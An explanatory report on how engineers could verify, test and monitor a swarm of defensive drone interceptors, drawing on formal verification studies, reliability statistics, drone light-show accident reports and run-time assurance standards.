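Suppose each interceptor reserves a block of air for the next second and tells its neighbours which one. The block must not overlap any other interceptor's, and the interceptor must stay inside it. An engineer then has to prove that one interceptor's flight controller can keep it inside its block, for example in gusts up to a certain strength. The interceptors are identical, so one proof covers all 20. If no blocks overlap and every interceptor stays in its own, no two can collide.

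In *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019) first verified the design of each vehicle, then used the combined specifications to verify the properties of the swarm. They applied this method to large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of autonomous sea vessels.

The second step is essential because a robot can follow the alpha algorithm exactly and still lose its group permanently, as Dixon and colleagues' counterexample shows. RoboStar, a research group at the University of York, has verified requirements for a single robot running that algorithm, but this does not rule out such a separation.

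Suppose unit A can stay in its block as long as unit B stays in its own, but otherwise has to swerve, and the same is true of B. An engineer could prove both statements without proving safety, because the statements depend on each other in a circle and both remain true if A and B swerve at the same moment.

The engineer can repair the argument by putting the guarantees in order of time. The engineer first proves that every unit starts inside its block, then that if all the units have met their guarantees up to now, each will meet its own for the next second, whatever the others do during that second. No unit can then be the first to breach its guarantee, so no breach can occur.

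This repair works for guarantees that something *always* holds, but it may fail for guarantees that something *eventually* happens. Suppose drone A is guaranteed to engage an attacker once drone B has given way, and B is guaranteed to engage once A has given way. If neither gives way, both guarantees hold without either drone engaging, and the attacker can reach the base.

If drone A's message reserving a block of airspace never reaches drone B, B may reserve an overlapping block. The two drones could then collide even if each stays inside its own block. Designers could protect against this by requiring each drone to wait until every neighbour has confirmed its reservation, but an enemy could then stop the drones from reserving any airspace by jamming their radios.

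In *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms*, Furbach, Clorius and colleagues (2026) study machines that must keep working when messages are late. They describe what each kind of machine should do, check the descriptions separately and combine them without building the full combined description, which can be exponentially larger than its parts.

The example is a warehouse in which a vehicle requests a part and a forklift delivers it. If two forklifts respond to the same request, the machines may disagree for a while about which delivery counts. The proof guarantees that once every message has reached every machine, all the machines will agree on one valid history and ignore the second delivery.

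A spare part on a warehouse floor is a minor nuisance, but two interceptors over the airbase might both respond to the same attacker and collide, and agreeing afterwards that only one should have responded wouldn't undo the collision. The guarantee also applies only once every message has arrived, and an interceptor that has destroyed itself or lost its link may never receive them. This kind of proof would suit the swarm's shared records, such as the list of attackers already destroyed, but an engagement needs a guarantee that holds while messages are still on their way.

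### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to the model, and the real swarm may behave differently. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, the study of cloakroom robots, gives an idea of how large the difference can be. It used simulation data to build its formal models, then compared the more detailed simulation with five real robots in runs of 200 seconds each.

| Average time per run | Detailed simulation (10 runs) | Real robots (5 runs) |
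|---|---|---|
| A robot was in the forbidden zone by the fire exit | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot was in the buffer zone around it | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot was in the buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The simulation's error was largest on the last row, the only one that depends on several robots being in the same place. Five runs are too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible that errors add up when an outcome depends on several robots, and a formal model built from the simulation would contain the same errors. The models did correctly predict that the real robots would break the fire-exit requirement.

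The software in the aircraft may also differ from the model. Trinh and colleagues wrote their model and robot code separately by hand, and compared them using selected tests. A mistake in translation could mean that a correct proof about the model doesn't apply to the code the robots run. AI-written proofs have the same limitation, because a proof checker can confirm every step but someone still has to show that the model describes the swarm.

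All the robots and machines in these studies follow rules that people wrote, whereas an airbase interceptor would probably recognise its targets with a neural network. An engineer can include the network without analysing its weights by allowing it to give any answer at any time in the model. If the program can still prove that no unit leaves the permitted area, the result holds however badly the network performs. But the program would immediately find a counterexample to "no unit ever engages a helicopter" in the same model. To rule out that counterexample, the engineer would have to assume that the network recognises helicopters, and that assumption lacks evidence.

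The model represents weather as a set of limits. A proof might cover gusts of up to 15 m/s, for example, and would not apply on a day with gusts of 20 m/s. But the base can measure the wind and keep the swarm on the ground when gusts exceed the limit.

Limits on an enemy are harder to set, because an enemy can look for conditions that the model leaves out. Model checking has an advantage over a list of test scenarios because the engineer can let the attackers turn at any time and let a jammer delete any message, and the program will search for the most damaging combination. But if the jammer may delete every message, no requirement that depends on the radio can hold. The engineer has to choose a limit, such as no more than three lost messages in a row, and the proof is valid only while the jamming stays within it. The safety case should state that limit as an assumption, with evidence about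 the jammers the base is likely to face and a rule for what each unit does when it misses a fourth message in a row.

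## Simulation, flight tests and what their numbers can show

A proof covers only a model of the swarm, so the airbase also needs tests of the software and drones that will fly. A simulator can run thousands of attacks overnight. Flight tests are slower, but they include gusts, radio interference and worn motors that the simulator may leave out. With either method, engineers have to work out how much they can infer from a series of good results about accidents that should almost never happen.

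### One swarm, checked in four ways

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* describes how University of Bristol researchers checked the same five cloakroom robots with a formal model, two simulators and a physical arena 3.7 metres square. In each run, the robots had 200 seconds to find three carriers (platforms that hold people's belongings) and take them to a deposit area without blocking the fire exit.

| Method | Runs | How realistic it was | Requirements checked |
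|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | Robots recognise every object correctly, and carriers vanish on delivery | Fire exit, stationary robots |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | Includes friction, collisions and noise, and runs the real robots' code | Fire exit |
| Physical robots | 5 | Real hardware, with cameras tracking each robot | Fire exit |
| Formal model | None of its own | Uses averages from the two simulations | About 55 properties, including both requirements |

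All four showed robots entering the forbidden zone by the fire exit. A robot was in the zone for 46 seconds per run in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in the runs with real robots. The gap between the two simulations was slightly larger. In the model built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the zone for only 14 of the 200 seconds.

The increase from 46 to 73 is better evidence about realism, because the detailed simulator and the real robots ran the same code. The cameras lost sight of robots underneath carriers, once for almost 23 seconds, so some of the increase could still be measurement error. The increase from 14 to 46 is harder to interpret, because the two simulators differed in both their physics and the robots' control software.

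Averaging suits a model of typical behaviour, but it can hide rare events. If two interceptors collided in one of 1,000 simulated attacks, the averages would hardly change, and a model built from them might contain no collision.

In the model, the swarm also broke the 10% limit on stationary robots. With only five robots, one stationary robot is 20% of the swarm, so the limit allows none. A percentage limit could cause the same problem for the airbase's swarm as it shrinks.

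The researchers report making only one change. In the simple simulation, a robot that had picked up a carrier went straight back to searching, so the designers added a separate delivery step at the verification engineers' request. The fire-exit beacon is still a proposal, as are better spacing and random time limits to stop robots from getting stuck avoiding one another. The methods revealed a fault in the group, but nobody has yet repeated the tests on a repaired swarm.

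### Choosing scenarios and searching for rare failures

Developers usually build up to flight tests in steps. The Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous* describes four. Developers first test each component alone, then the complete software in a simulated world, then the software on real hardware with simulated surroundings, and finally the drones in flight. They use the simulated world to test bad weather, jamming and unexpected obstacles that would be dangerous or expensive to reproduce outdoors.

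Testers still have to choose the scenarios. An attack on the airbase might depend on ten things, such as the number of attackers, their speed, the wind, the share of lost messages and the position of a helicopter. With five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. A common shortcut is to choose a few dozen runs in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. These runs would catch a failure that needs only strong wind and many lost messages, but could miss one that also needs a helicopter nearby.

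Engineers can also use a program to search for attacks that make the swarm fail. They give each simulated attack a score, such as the smallest distance between any two interceptors. The program runs 1,000 random attacks, keeps the 50 with the smallest distances, makes small changes to them and runs them again. After several rounds it may find a collision that random testing would have taken years to produce. But the program searches only for what the score measures, so if the score is the distance between interceptors, it would discard an attack in which they stayed well apart but dropped debris on the town.

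Such a search also can't show how often a failure happens. If 30 of the last 1,000 runs ended in a collision, that doesn't mean 3% of real attacks would end in one, because the program chose those runs for being dangerous.

A method called *splitting* can estimate the rate by breaking a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose that in 1 of 20 simulated attacks, two interceptors come within 100 metres of each other. The program saves those moments and restarts from them many times with new gusts and message delays. If 1 in 20 of the restarted runs comes within 50 metres, and 1 in 20 of the runs restarted from there comes within 20 metres, the estimated probability is

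1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1 in 8,000.

A few thousand short runs can give this estimate, whereas ordinary random testing would need about 80,000 attacks to produce ten such approaches.

Every estimate of this kind depends on how often the engineers assume each condition occurs. The base can look up how often the wind exceeds 15 m/s, but not how often a new type of decoy will appear, because the enemy decides when to use it. It seems best to give the failure rate for a stated mix of attacks and separately list the worst cases that the search found, without assigning them probabilities.

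### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Engineers can measure a simulator's error by flying a scenario, feeding the recorded wind and message delays into the simulator, and comparing the results. For the airbase, they might compare the smallest distance between units and the times taken to assign a target and to turn away after a stop command.

Suppose they do this for 50 practice engagements, and the simulator never overestimates the smallest distance between interceptors by more than 15 metres. They could then require simulated interceptors to stay 35 metres apart to show that real ones stay 20 metres apart. But if the simulator overestimated the distance by more than 15 metres in 6% of engagements, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 50 would reveal it. The airbase wants close approaches in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, so it would still know too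 little about the simulator's rare errors.

The measured gap between simulation and flight also applies only to conditions like those of the test flights. A comparison with 12 interceptors in light wind can't show how accurate the simulator is with 20 in strong gusts, when the motors may be at full power and unable to correct the drones' positions. Flight tests should therefore include conditions close to the swarm's limits.

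### How many hours a test would need

If harmful group failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is

e^(−λt).

The chance that a swarm with failure rate λ flies *t* hours without a failure falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3. If a swarm passes such a test, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*t*, because a swarm with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

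To show a failure rate below one per 10 million hours, the airbase would need about 30 million hours without a failure. Ten swarms flying 8 hours a day would log 29,200 hours a year, so the test would take about 1,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 1,600 years.

| Claim | Test needed if nothing fails | Time with ten swarms |
|---|---|---|
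| Two units come too close in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements | 3,000 engagements | 10 months, at one practice engagement per swarm per day |
| Units leave the area less than once in 10,000 swarm-hours | 30,000 swarm-hours | 1 year |
| Harmful group failure less than once in 10 million swarm-hours | 30 million swarm-hours | 1,000 years |
| Harmful group failure less than once in a billion swarm-hours | 3 billion swarm-hours | 100,000 years |

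Even these figures are optimistic, because not every hour is equally useful. If a swarm patrols quietly for most of its 8 hours and practises interceptions for only 10 minutes, it spends just 1/48 of its time on the behaviour that matters most, and the 1,000 years become almost 50,000.

The two easier claims in the table are feasible to demonstrate, which fits the wider literature. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more positive. It argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow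 a standard. This is a reason for the airbase to measure close approaches, even though nobody can measure the rate of fatal accidents.

A thousand computers, each simulating flight ten times faster than real time, could cover 30 million hours in about four months instead of 1,000 years. But this would give the failure rate in simulation, which would not count accidents from causes the simulator leaves out.

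In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked at two other ways to avoid such long tests. One uses *reliability growth models*, which track how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, and project that trend forward. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need far too much testing when the software has to be extremely reliable.

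The other way to avoid a long test is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, test each one, and multiply their failure rates as if they failed independently. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Engineers would have to watch both versions for about 300 million hours to check that they fail together only once in 100 million hours, so they would still need a long test.

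### Adding other evidence with Bayesian methods

The figure of 30 million hours leaves out everything engineers know before the test begins, such as how carefully the developers worked. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge. They start from a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and update it with the results. But nobody can really justify a complete prior for a new swarm.

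Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only part of their prior belief, for example that they are 90% sure the software has no fault that could cause a particular accident. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

Suppose the airbase's engineers are 90% sure that their coordination software can never cause a harmful group failure. In the most pessimistic case, the remaining 10% all falls on a rate just above the limit of 1 in 10 million, because software that narrowly misses the limit is the hardest to tell from software that meets it. After *t* hours without a failure, their confidence that the swarm meets the limit is

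0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−*t*/10,000,000)).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 7.5 million hours, a quarter of the earlier figure. Ten swarms would still need about 250 years to accumulate those hours, and their first year would raise confidence only from 90% to 90.03%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the engineers' original judgement, so a reviewer should spend most of the time on the evidence for the 90%.

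Flying experience is more useful for the less ambitious question of whether the swarms will get through the next year without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out worst-case answers to questions of this type. In a simple version, engineers who were 90% sure at the start can say after one year without a failure that another, equally busy year has at least a 97% chance of being failure-free. If they were only 50% sure, the figure is 83%. Even a 3% risk is about nine times the limit, which allows ten swarms a combined 0.3% chance of a failure each year.

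An authority could use such short-range predictions to expand the swarm's use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars that Bishop and colleagues call *confidence bootstrapping*. Early use is limited to contain the risk, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. At the airbase, the swarm might begin on the side away from the town. But experience from one stage can't simply count in full towards the next, because moving to the other side would change the conditions, and so would going from 5 interceptors to 20.

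These calculations have two other weaknesses for a swarm. Believing that the software has no relevant fault might be reasonable for a short, carefully checked program, but not for a neural network that is expected to make mistakes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* therefore extends the method to tests in which some failures occur. The simplest calculations also assume that tests are independent, but ten flights in the same calm week are hardly independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous test failed.

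### Why drone-hours can't replace swarm-hours

If each hour of swarm flight counts as 20 drone-hours, a developer could reach 30 million drone-hours with 1.5 million hours of swarm flight. Drone-hours are a fair measure for faults that affect single drones independently, such as a cracked propeller, but failures of the whole group must be counted against swarm-hours. If no group failures occur in those 1.5 million hours, the 95% upper limit on their rate is 1 per 500,000 swarm-hours, 20 times higher than the limit calculated from drone-hours.

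Flying in smaller groups gives even weaker evidence about collisions within the swarm. Four groups of five log as many drone-hours as one group of 20, but they contain only 40 pairs that could collide, instead of 190. Drones that fly alone provide no evidence about these collisions, however many hours they log.

Counting drone-hours for a large fleet can also make a pilot's experience look greater than it is. In July 2023, an Australian pilot launched 500 drones for a light show. The pilot had previously made 32 flights with between 10 and 1,050 drones, totalling about 6 hours. If each of those flights had used 500 drones, the total would have been 3,000 drone-hours. But there were only 32 flights, and even if all 32 had gone perfectly, they would show only that fewer than about 9% of such flights go wrong.

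### When a whole fleet fails at once

That show took place at Docklands in Melbourne, and 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the harbour. The drones were all the same model, with a wind limit of 8 m/s. The crew's last reading on the ground was 7 m/s, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) that the wind reached 18.5 m/s in the air. At one point, 397 drones reported that they were out of position. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, so those that drifted from their planned paths began to collide.

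This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes many units fail together. Spare drones don't protect against it, because wind too strong for one drone is too strong for the spares as well. At Docklands, the wind also made the exclusion zone less effective at protecting the public. The operator's method for sizing the zone assumed that the wind stayed within the drones' limit, and the crew kept people 47 to 54 metres away. The ATSB calculated that at twice the wind limit, the zone would have had to be more than 100 metres wide.

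The pilot tried to stop the show by ordering the whole fleet to hold position, and the drones received the order. Their motors couldn't both hold them against the wind and keep them in the air, so most of them sank into the water while the screen still showed them holding position. This would have passed a test that counts a stop command as successful once every unit has acknowledged it. To test its own stop command, the airbase should measure where the interceptors go after the command, including in the strongest wind they may fly in.

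The night before, the crew had tested ten drones in a hover at 10 metres. They would have learned little more about the wind at show height by repeating the test with all 500. The ATSB found that a single drone sent up to show height before the launch would very probably have met the same conditions as the fleet. The operator's wind plan included this option, but neither pilot knew about it. They also didn't know that their screen displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit.

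The shared fault at the 2024 Orlando light show was in the data. The 7° rotation brought the show about 18 metres closer to the audience, and the pilot also set its centre about 5 metres from the right place. The software then gave drones the wrong flight paths, some of which crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. These details come from the NTSB's final report, as summarised in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026). The pilot lost control of 43 drones, and the one that hit the child was travelling at about 45 mph, according to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

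The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the centre over the launch site. It also found that the company had no formal process for a second person to check the settings independently. More test flights with correct settings would not have exposed this weakness. The company now requires two certified pilots at every show and an independent check of the settings.

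On 25 May 2026, a light show over Sydney Harbour lost 89 drones, and the ATSB (2026) opened an investigation. *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio frequency during take-off and said that some drones had made emergency landings because their positions were no longer accurate enough.

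Other failures affect only one drone. In a British show with 540 drones, one left the formation. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), vibration, possibly from a worn motor, caused an error in its height estimate. The drone climbed to 196 metres before its motors cut out, and it landed 50 metres outside the safety area. Failures per drone-hour are a reasonable measure of how often single-drone failures happen.

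The airbase's interceptors would share everything that failed across whole fleets in these shows. Unlike scripted drones, they would also act on each other's messages. The engineers should list what all 20 interceptors have in common, including the weather, map, satellite positioning signal, radio channel, settings and software. They can then deliberately introduce a fault in each, first in simulation and then, where it is safe, in flight. For example, they could load a map rotated by 7° or shift every unit's position by 50 metres. Because the fault is present in every run, a few runs may be enough to see how the swarm responds. These runs can't show how often the fault will occur in real use, so the base also needs checks that catch it before launch.

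### Most flagged objects may be harmless

All 20 interceptors also share the same target-recognition software, and its test results are easy to misread. Suppose the airbase's sensors track 10,000 objects over several months. Ten are hostile drones, and the rest are birds, helicopters, light aircraft and friendly drones. The software recognises every hostile drone and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless objects.

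| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless | 10 | 9,980 | 9,990 |

Suppose 10 hostile and 10,000 harmless objects appear near a base, and the software flags every hostile object and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 20 objects, half of them harmless, even though it classifies 99.9% of all objects correctly. A laboratory test with 500 hostile and 500 harmless objects could easily miss this problem. The same software would flag all the hostile objects and an average of 0.5 harmless ones, so about 99.9% of its alarms would be correct. A test report should therefore give the false-alarm rate and the mix of objects expected at the base, both on quiet days and during attacks.

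The overall false-alarm rate can also be low even if the software often makes the most dangerous mistakes. Suppose 100 of the harmless objects are helicopters and all ten false alarms are among them. The overall rate would still be 0.1%, but the software would be wrong about one helicopter in ten. Those mistakes could kill the crews, whereas flagging birds would waste interceptors. To show with 95% confidence that the software flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 helicopters, the base would need about 3,000 helicopter flights without a false alarm. The flights would have to cover different helicopter types, angles and weather, because 3,000 pictures of one helicopter on one afternoon are closer to one test than to 3,000.

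A vote among the interceptors looks like an easy improvement. Suppose three units examine each object and flag it only if at least two agree. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million,

and the swarm would wrongly flag 0.03 of the 9,990 harmless objects instead of 10. But all three units run the same classifier, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Suppose nine of the ten false alarms come from objects that mislead the classifier from every angle. The vote can then remove only the tenth, which might have come from glare in one unit's camera.

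A check based on different information would help more. Many aircraft carry a transponder, a radio device that identifies them. If 19 out of 20 helicopters had a working one and the swarm never engaged an aircraft that was transmitting a valid identity, then out of ten helicopters wrongly flagged by the classifier, an average of 0.5 would still be at risk of engagement. This average assumes that the two checks fail independently. A helicopter crew might switch off its transponder to hide from the enemy during an attack, which is also when the interceptors are most likely to be in the air.

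## Limiting the swarm in flight: monitors and separation checks

No realistic test can show that the airbase swarm's planning software causes an accident less than once in 10 million hours. Run-time assurance makes safety depend less on that software. The planner still flies the interceptor, but a much simpler monitor checks a few limits many times a second and takes over when the interceptor is about to break one. Engineers then need their strongest evidence only for the monitor and the code that flies the manoeuvre that follows, both of which can be short programs.

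### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, thoroughly checked controller can take over from the sophisticated one normally in use. NASA later gave small drones several monitors, including one for avoiding the ground and one for staying inside a boundary. According to NASA slides, the FAA heard about this work, and the standards body ASTM International set up a group to turn it into a standard, F3269, which was published in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

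In the standard's terms, an airbase interceptor would have five parts.

- The *complex function* is the planner, which chooses targets and flight paths. It may contain a neural network.
- The *input manager* checks incoming data before the monitor uses them.
- The *safety monitor* compares the interceptor's state with the limits.
- The *switch* passes on either the planner's commands or the backup's.
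- The *recovery function* is the backup, such as a short program that turns the interceptor back towards the middle of the permitted area.

The monitor has to act before the interceptor reaches a limit. Suppose an interceptor is flying straight at the edge of the permitted area at 75 m/s and can turn with an acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times gravity. It needs 75²/30, or about 190 metres, to turn away. If the monitor and switch take 0.2 seconds to react, the interceptor covers another 15 metres first, so the recovery has to start about 200 metres from the edge.

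A monitor that ignored the direction of flight would close off a strip 200 metres wide just inside the boundary, which is 19% of a square area 4 km across. A monitor that took direction into account would leave most of the strip open to the planner, but it would be a longer program with more to verify. The designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If this happens at the same distance from the boundary as the original handover, the interceptor may switch back and forth several times a second.

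### What the standard asks for

The planner itself doesn't need the evidence that DO-178C would normally require, and developers can change the planner after approval without repeating most of the work. This is useful for a defensive swarm because its opponents keep changing their tactics.

The monitor, switch and recovery function must have the assurance level that the planner would otherwise have needed. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a function that calls for DAL A needs a DAL A monitor. Keeping the airbase's units apart also calls for DAL A. This approach reduces the assurance work because the monitor is small, whereas the rules that let two independent functions share a target reduce it by allowing a lower level.

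The standard also requires *coverage*, which means that wherever the planner may operate, a monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developers must add it or forbid the aircraft to operate there. For example, if the recovery turn works only in winds up to 15 m/s, the interceptor must not fly in stronger winds, even if the planner can handle them.

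How much the method helps depends on what the monitor needs to know.

| Limit | What the monitor needs to know | Where it gets this |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the area | The unit's position and the boundary | Satellite positioning and the loaded map |
| Don't exceed the number of engagements | How many the unit has left | A fixed share for each unit |
| Keep away from other units | Where the neighbours are and where they are heading | Radio messages or the unit's own sensors |
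| Don't drop debris on the town | Where the wreckage would land | Both aircraft's positions and speeds, and the wind |
| Don't engage friendly aircraft | What the target is | A transponder, or the same neural network that the monitor should be checking |

Target identity is the hardest of these to check. To overrule a network that mistakes a helicopter for a drone, the monitor would need a more reliable way to recognise helicopters. If engineers had one assured to DAL A, they could use it in place of the network. Run-time assurance is therefore much more useful for enforcing the boundary than for recognising targets.

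### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A monitor can intervene without taking over completely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts the Simplex method, which switches to a backup controller, with filters that adjust the planner's command only as much as the limit requires. A filter lets safe commands through unchanged, as *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes.

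Many filters use a *barrier function*, a quantity that is positive while the system is safe and falls to zero at the limit. For two interceptors that must stay 20 metres apart, it could be the distance between them minus 20 metres. The filter then limits how fast this quantity may shrink, for example to a quarter of its value per second:

closing speed ≤ 0.25 × (distance − 20).

At 620 metres, the two may approach each other at up to 150 m/s, the combined speed of a head-on approach. At 220 metres the limit is 50 m/s, at 60 metres it is 10 m/s, and at 20 metres they may not get any closer. An interceptor might satisfy the rule by changing its angle slightly and continue its pursuit, whereas a Simplex monitor would end it.

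The rule works only if the interceptors can slow their approach as quickly as it requires. In the head-on case, each must decelerate at about 19 m/s², roughly twice gravity. The filter also needs the neighbour's current position. At a closing speed of 150 m/s, a position that is half a second old is wrong by 75 metres. The filter still needs a backup, because when an interceptor has three neighbours close by and the boundary behind it, there may be no command that satisfies every limit at once.

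### A monitor for every drone in a search swarm

In August 2026, Giacomossi and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden published a design that applies run-time assurance to their search swarm. Each drone carries software at three assurance levels.

| Software | Level | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm planning, object detection and collision avoidance | D | One mission computer |
| Flight control and navigation | C | Two flight computers |
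| Safety monitor | B | A separate unit with its own wiring |

The separate wiring prevents a flood of messages on the drone's main network from blocking the monitor's commands. The monitor limits the drone's speed if a motor turns at the wrong speed or the battery runs low. It makes the drone land if satellite positioning becomes too imprecise, and sends the drone home if the radio link to the other drones fails.

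The design's main addition is to report the fault to the rest of the swarm. The monitor rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed, and the planner broadcasts these ratings. When the drones divide up the work, they give a drone with degraded propulsion an infinite penalty for tasks that need agile flying, so its neighbours take those tasks over. The degraded drone can still take easier tasks, such as relaying radio messages.

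After a motor fault, the monitor has 50 milliseconds to detect it and another 50 to limit the drone. The neighbours should hear about it within 200 milliseconds and reassign the work within 500. The target of 100 milliseconds comes from how quickly a drone with six rotors tips over when one side loses thrust. With the paper's example values, it accelerates into the tilt at 120 radians per second squared and has to recover before it reaches 30°, or 0.52 radians. That takes

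√(2 × 0.52 / 120) ≈ 0.093 seconds.

A monitor that used the full 100 milliseconds would be slightly too late for this drone. Giacomossi and colleagues leave the exact limit to hardware tests.

So far this is a design on paper, with no flight tests. The extra hardware also limits it to drones of more than about 10 kg, so it may not fit a small, cheap interceptor.

### What the monitor's 99.91% covers

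The design's central calculation concerns uncontrolled crashes of a single drone, which must happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. A flight computer fails about once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor catches a share *C* of those failures. The monitor itself fails undetected about once in 100 million hours. The design meets the limit if

10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷.

Subtracting the monitor's own failures leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ for the flight-computer failures it misses. Dividing by 10⁻⁴ gives 1 − *C* < 0.0009, so the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of flight-computer failures. If the computer failed ten times as often, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.991% of them, and if the computer failed a tenth as often, more than 99.1%.

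Engineers can test such a figure by introducing faults on purpose. If the monitor caught all of about 3,300 faults, they could say with 95% confidence that it catches more than 99.91% of faults like those. This is far easier than flying for 30 million hours, but the introduced faults have to resemble those that occur in service. Giacomossi and colleagues leave these tests to future work, and acknowledge that a shared power supply or clock could disable the monitor and the mission computer together.

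The sum leaves out the chance of a second failure while a damaged drone flies home. For a ten-minute return, the paper puts this chance at 1.7 in 100,000 and wrongly describes it as below the limit of 1 in 10 million. The omission is harmless if such returns are rare. With one return every 10,000 hours, second failures would cause 1.7 crashes per billion hours. But the omission could matter for interceptors that went home every time someone jammed their radio, because they would make the trip much more often.

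A larger problem is that the paper also compares the remaining risk of a collision between drones with one in 10 million, although its limit for collisions is one in a billion. To meet the stricter limit with a monitor that misses 0.09% of faults, the planner's fault rate would have to satisfy

fault rate × 0.0009 < 10⁻⁹,

which is less than about one fault in 900,000 hours. That is a lot to ask of a planner at DAL D, a level meant for functions that may fail once in 1,000 hours. Demonstrating it would take about 2.7 million hours of operation without a fault. If the planner sent a bad path once in 10,000 hours instead, the monitor would have to catch 99.999% of them.

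Even this calculation is optimistic, because the 99.91% refers to failures of the flight computer. None of the three rules compares one drone's path with another's, so the paper gives no reason to think the monitor would catch the same share of paths that lead to a collision. Both layers of collision avoidance run on the same mission computer. If that computer stopped, the monitor would detect it and send the drone home, but it might not detect wrong answers from a computer that was still running. The airbase would therefore need a monitor that checks the distance between drones.

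### A separation check that has flown outdoors

Researchers have tested very few such checks under realistic conditions. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling and verifying swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiments and only 1% involved outdoor flights with more than three drones.

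A study led from the University of Nebraska covers 140 outdoor drone flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones each. Every half second, each drone calculates its *reachable set*, a box of the positions it could reach in the next 4 seconds given its current motion and the error in its satellite positioning. It broadcasts this box and compares it with those it receives. If its box overlaps another, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

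Calculating the box takes about 5 milliseconds. A rough box is quicker to calculate but larger, so it stops drones that would have missed each other. In one of the paper's examples, two boxes overlapped after 1 millisecond of computing but not after 50.

To test the check, the researchers interrupted a tracking mission and ordered all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and avoided every one. This is the best flight evidence here for a separation monitor. If the attempts were independent, 140 successes show with 95% confidence that the check fails in less than about 2% of cases. The airbase's target is for units to come too close in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements.

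The drones also flew at no more than 10 m/s, covering at most 40 metres in 4 seconds. An airbase interceptor at 75 m/s covers 300 metres in that time, so its box would be much longer. The box also assumes that the drone roughly continues its current motion. An interceptor following a target that swerves could accelerate sideways at 30 m/s², which would put it 15 metres off its predicted path after one second and 240 metres after four. A box large enough to allow for such turns would overlap with the neighbours' boxes most of the time, and the monitor would keep interrupting safe interceptions.

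### When the messages don't arrive

The weakest part of the Nebraska system was the radio. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues estimate that the small onboard computer could check a swarm of almost 4,000 drones, but that the radio network would fail at a much smaller swarm size.

A drone that gets no message detects no collision and flies on. With a check every half second, eight messages go out in the 4 seconds before a collision. If each has a 40% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of missing all eight is

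0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%,

or about 1 in 1,500. The neighbour may still receive a message going the other way and stop, though the first drone could then fly into it.

Messages that arrive too late don't help either. The average delay was 0.3 to 0.6 seconds in one test flight, but the longest delay in the second round of tests was 2.8 seconds. The last column of this table assumes that a drone needs 1.5 seconds to stop.

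| Delay | Messages that can arrive before the collision | Chance of missing them all | Chance that none arrives in time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 | 0.07% | 1% |
| 1 s | 7 | 0.16% | 2.6% |
| 2.8 s | 3 | 6.4% | 100% |

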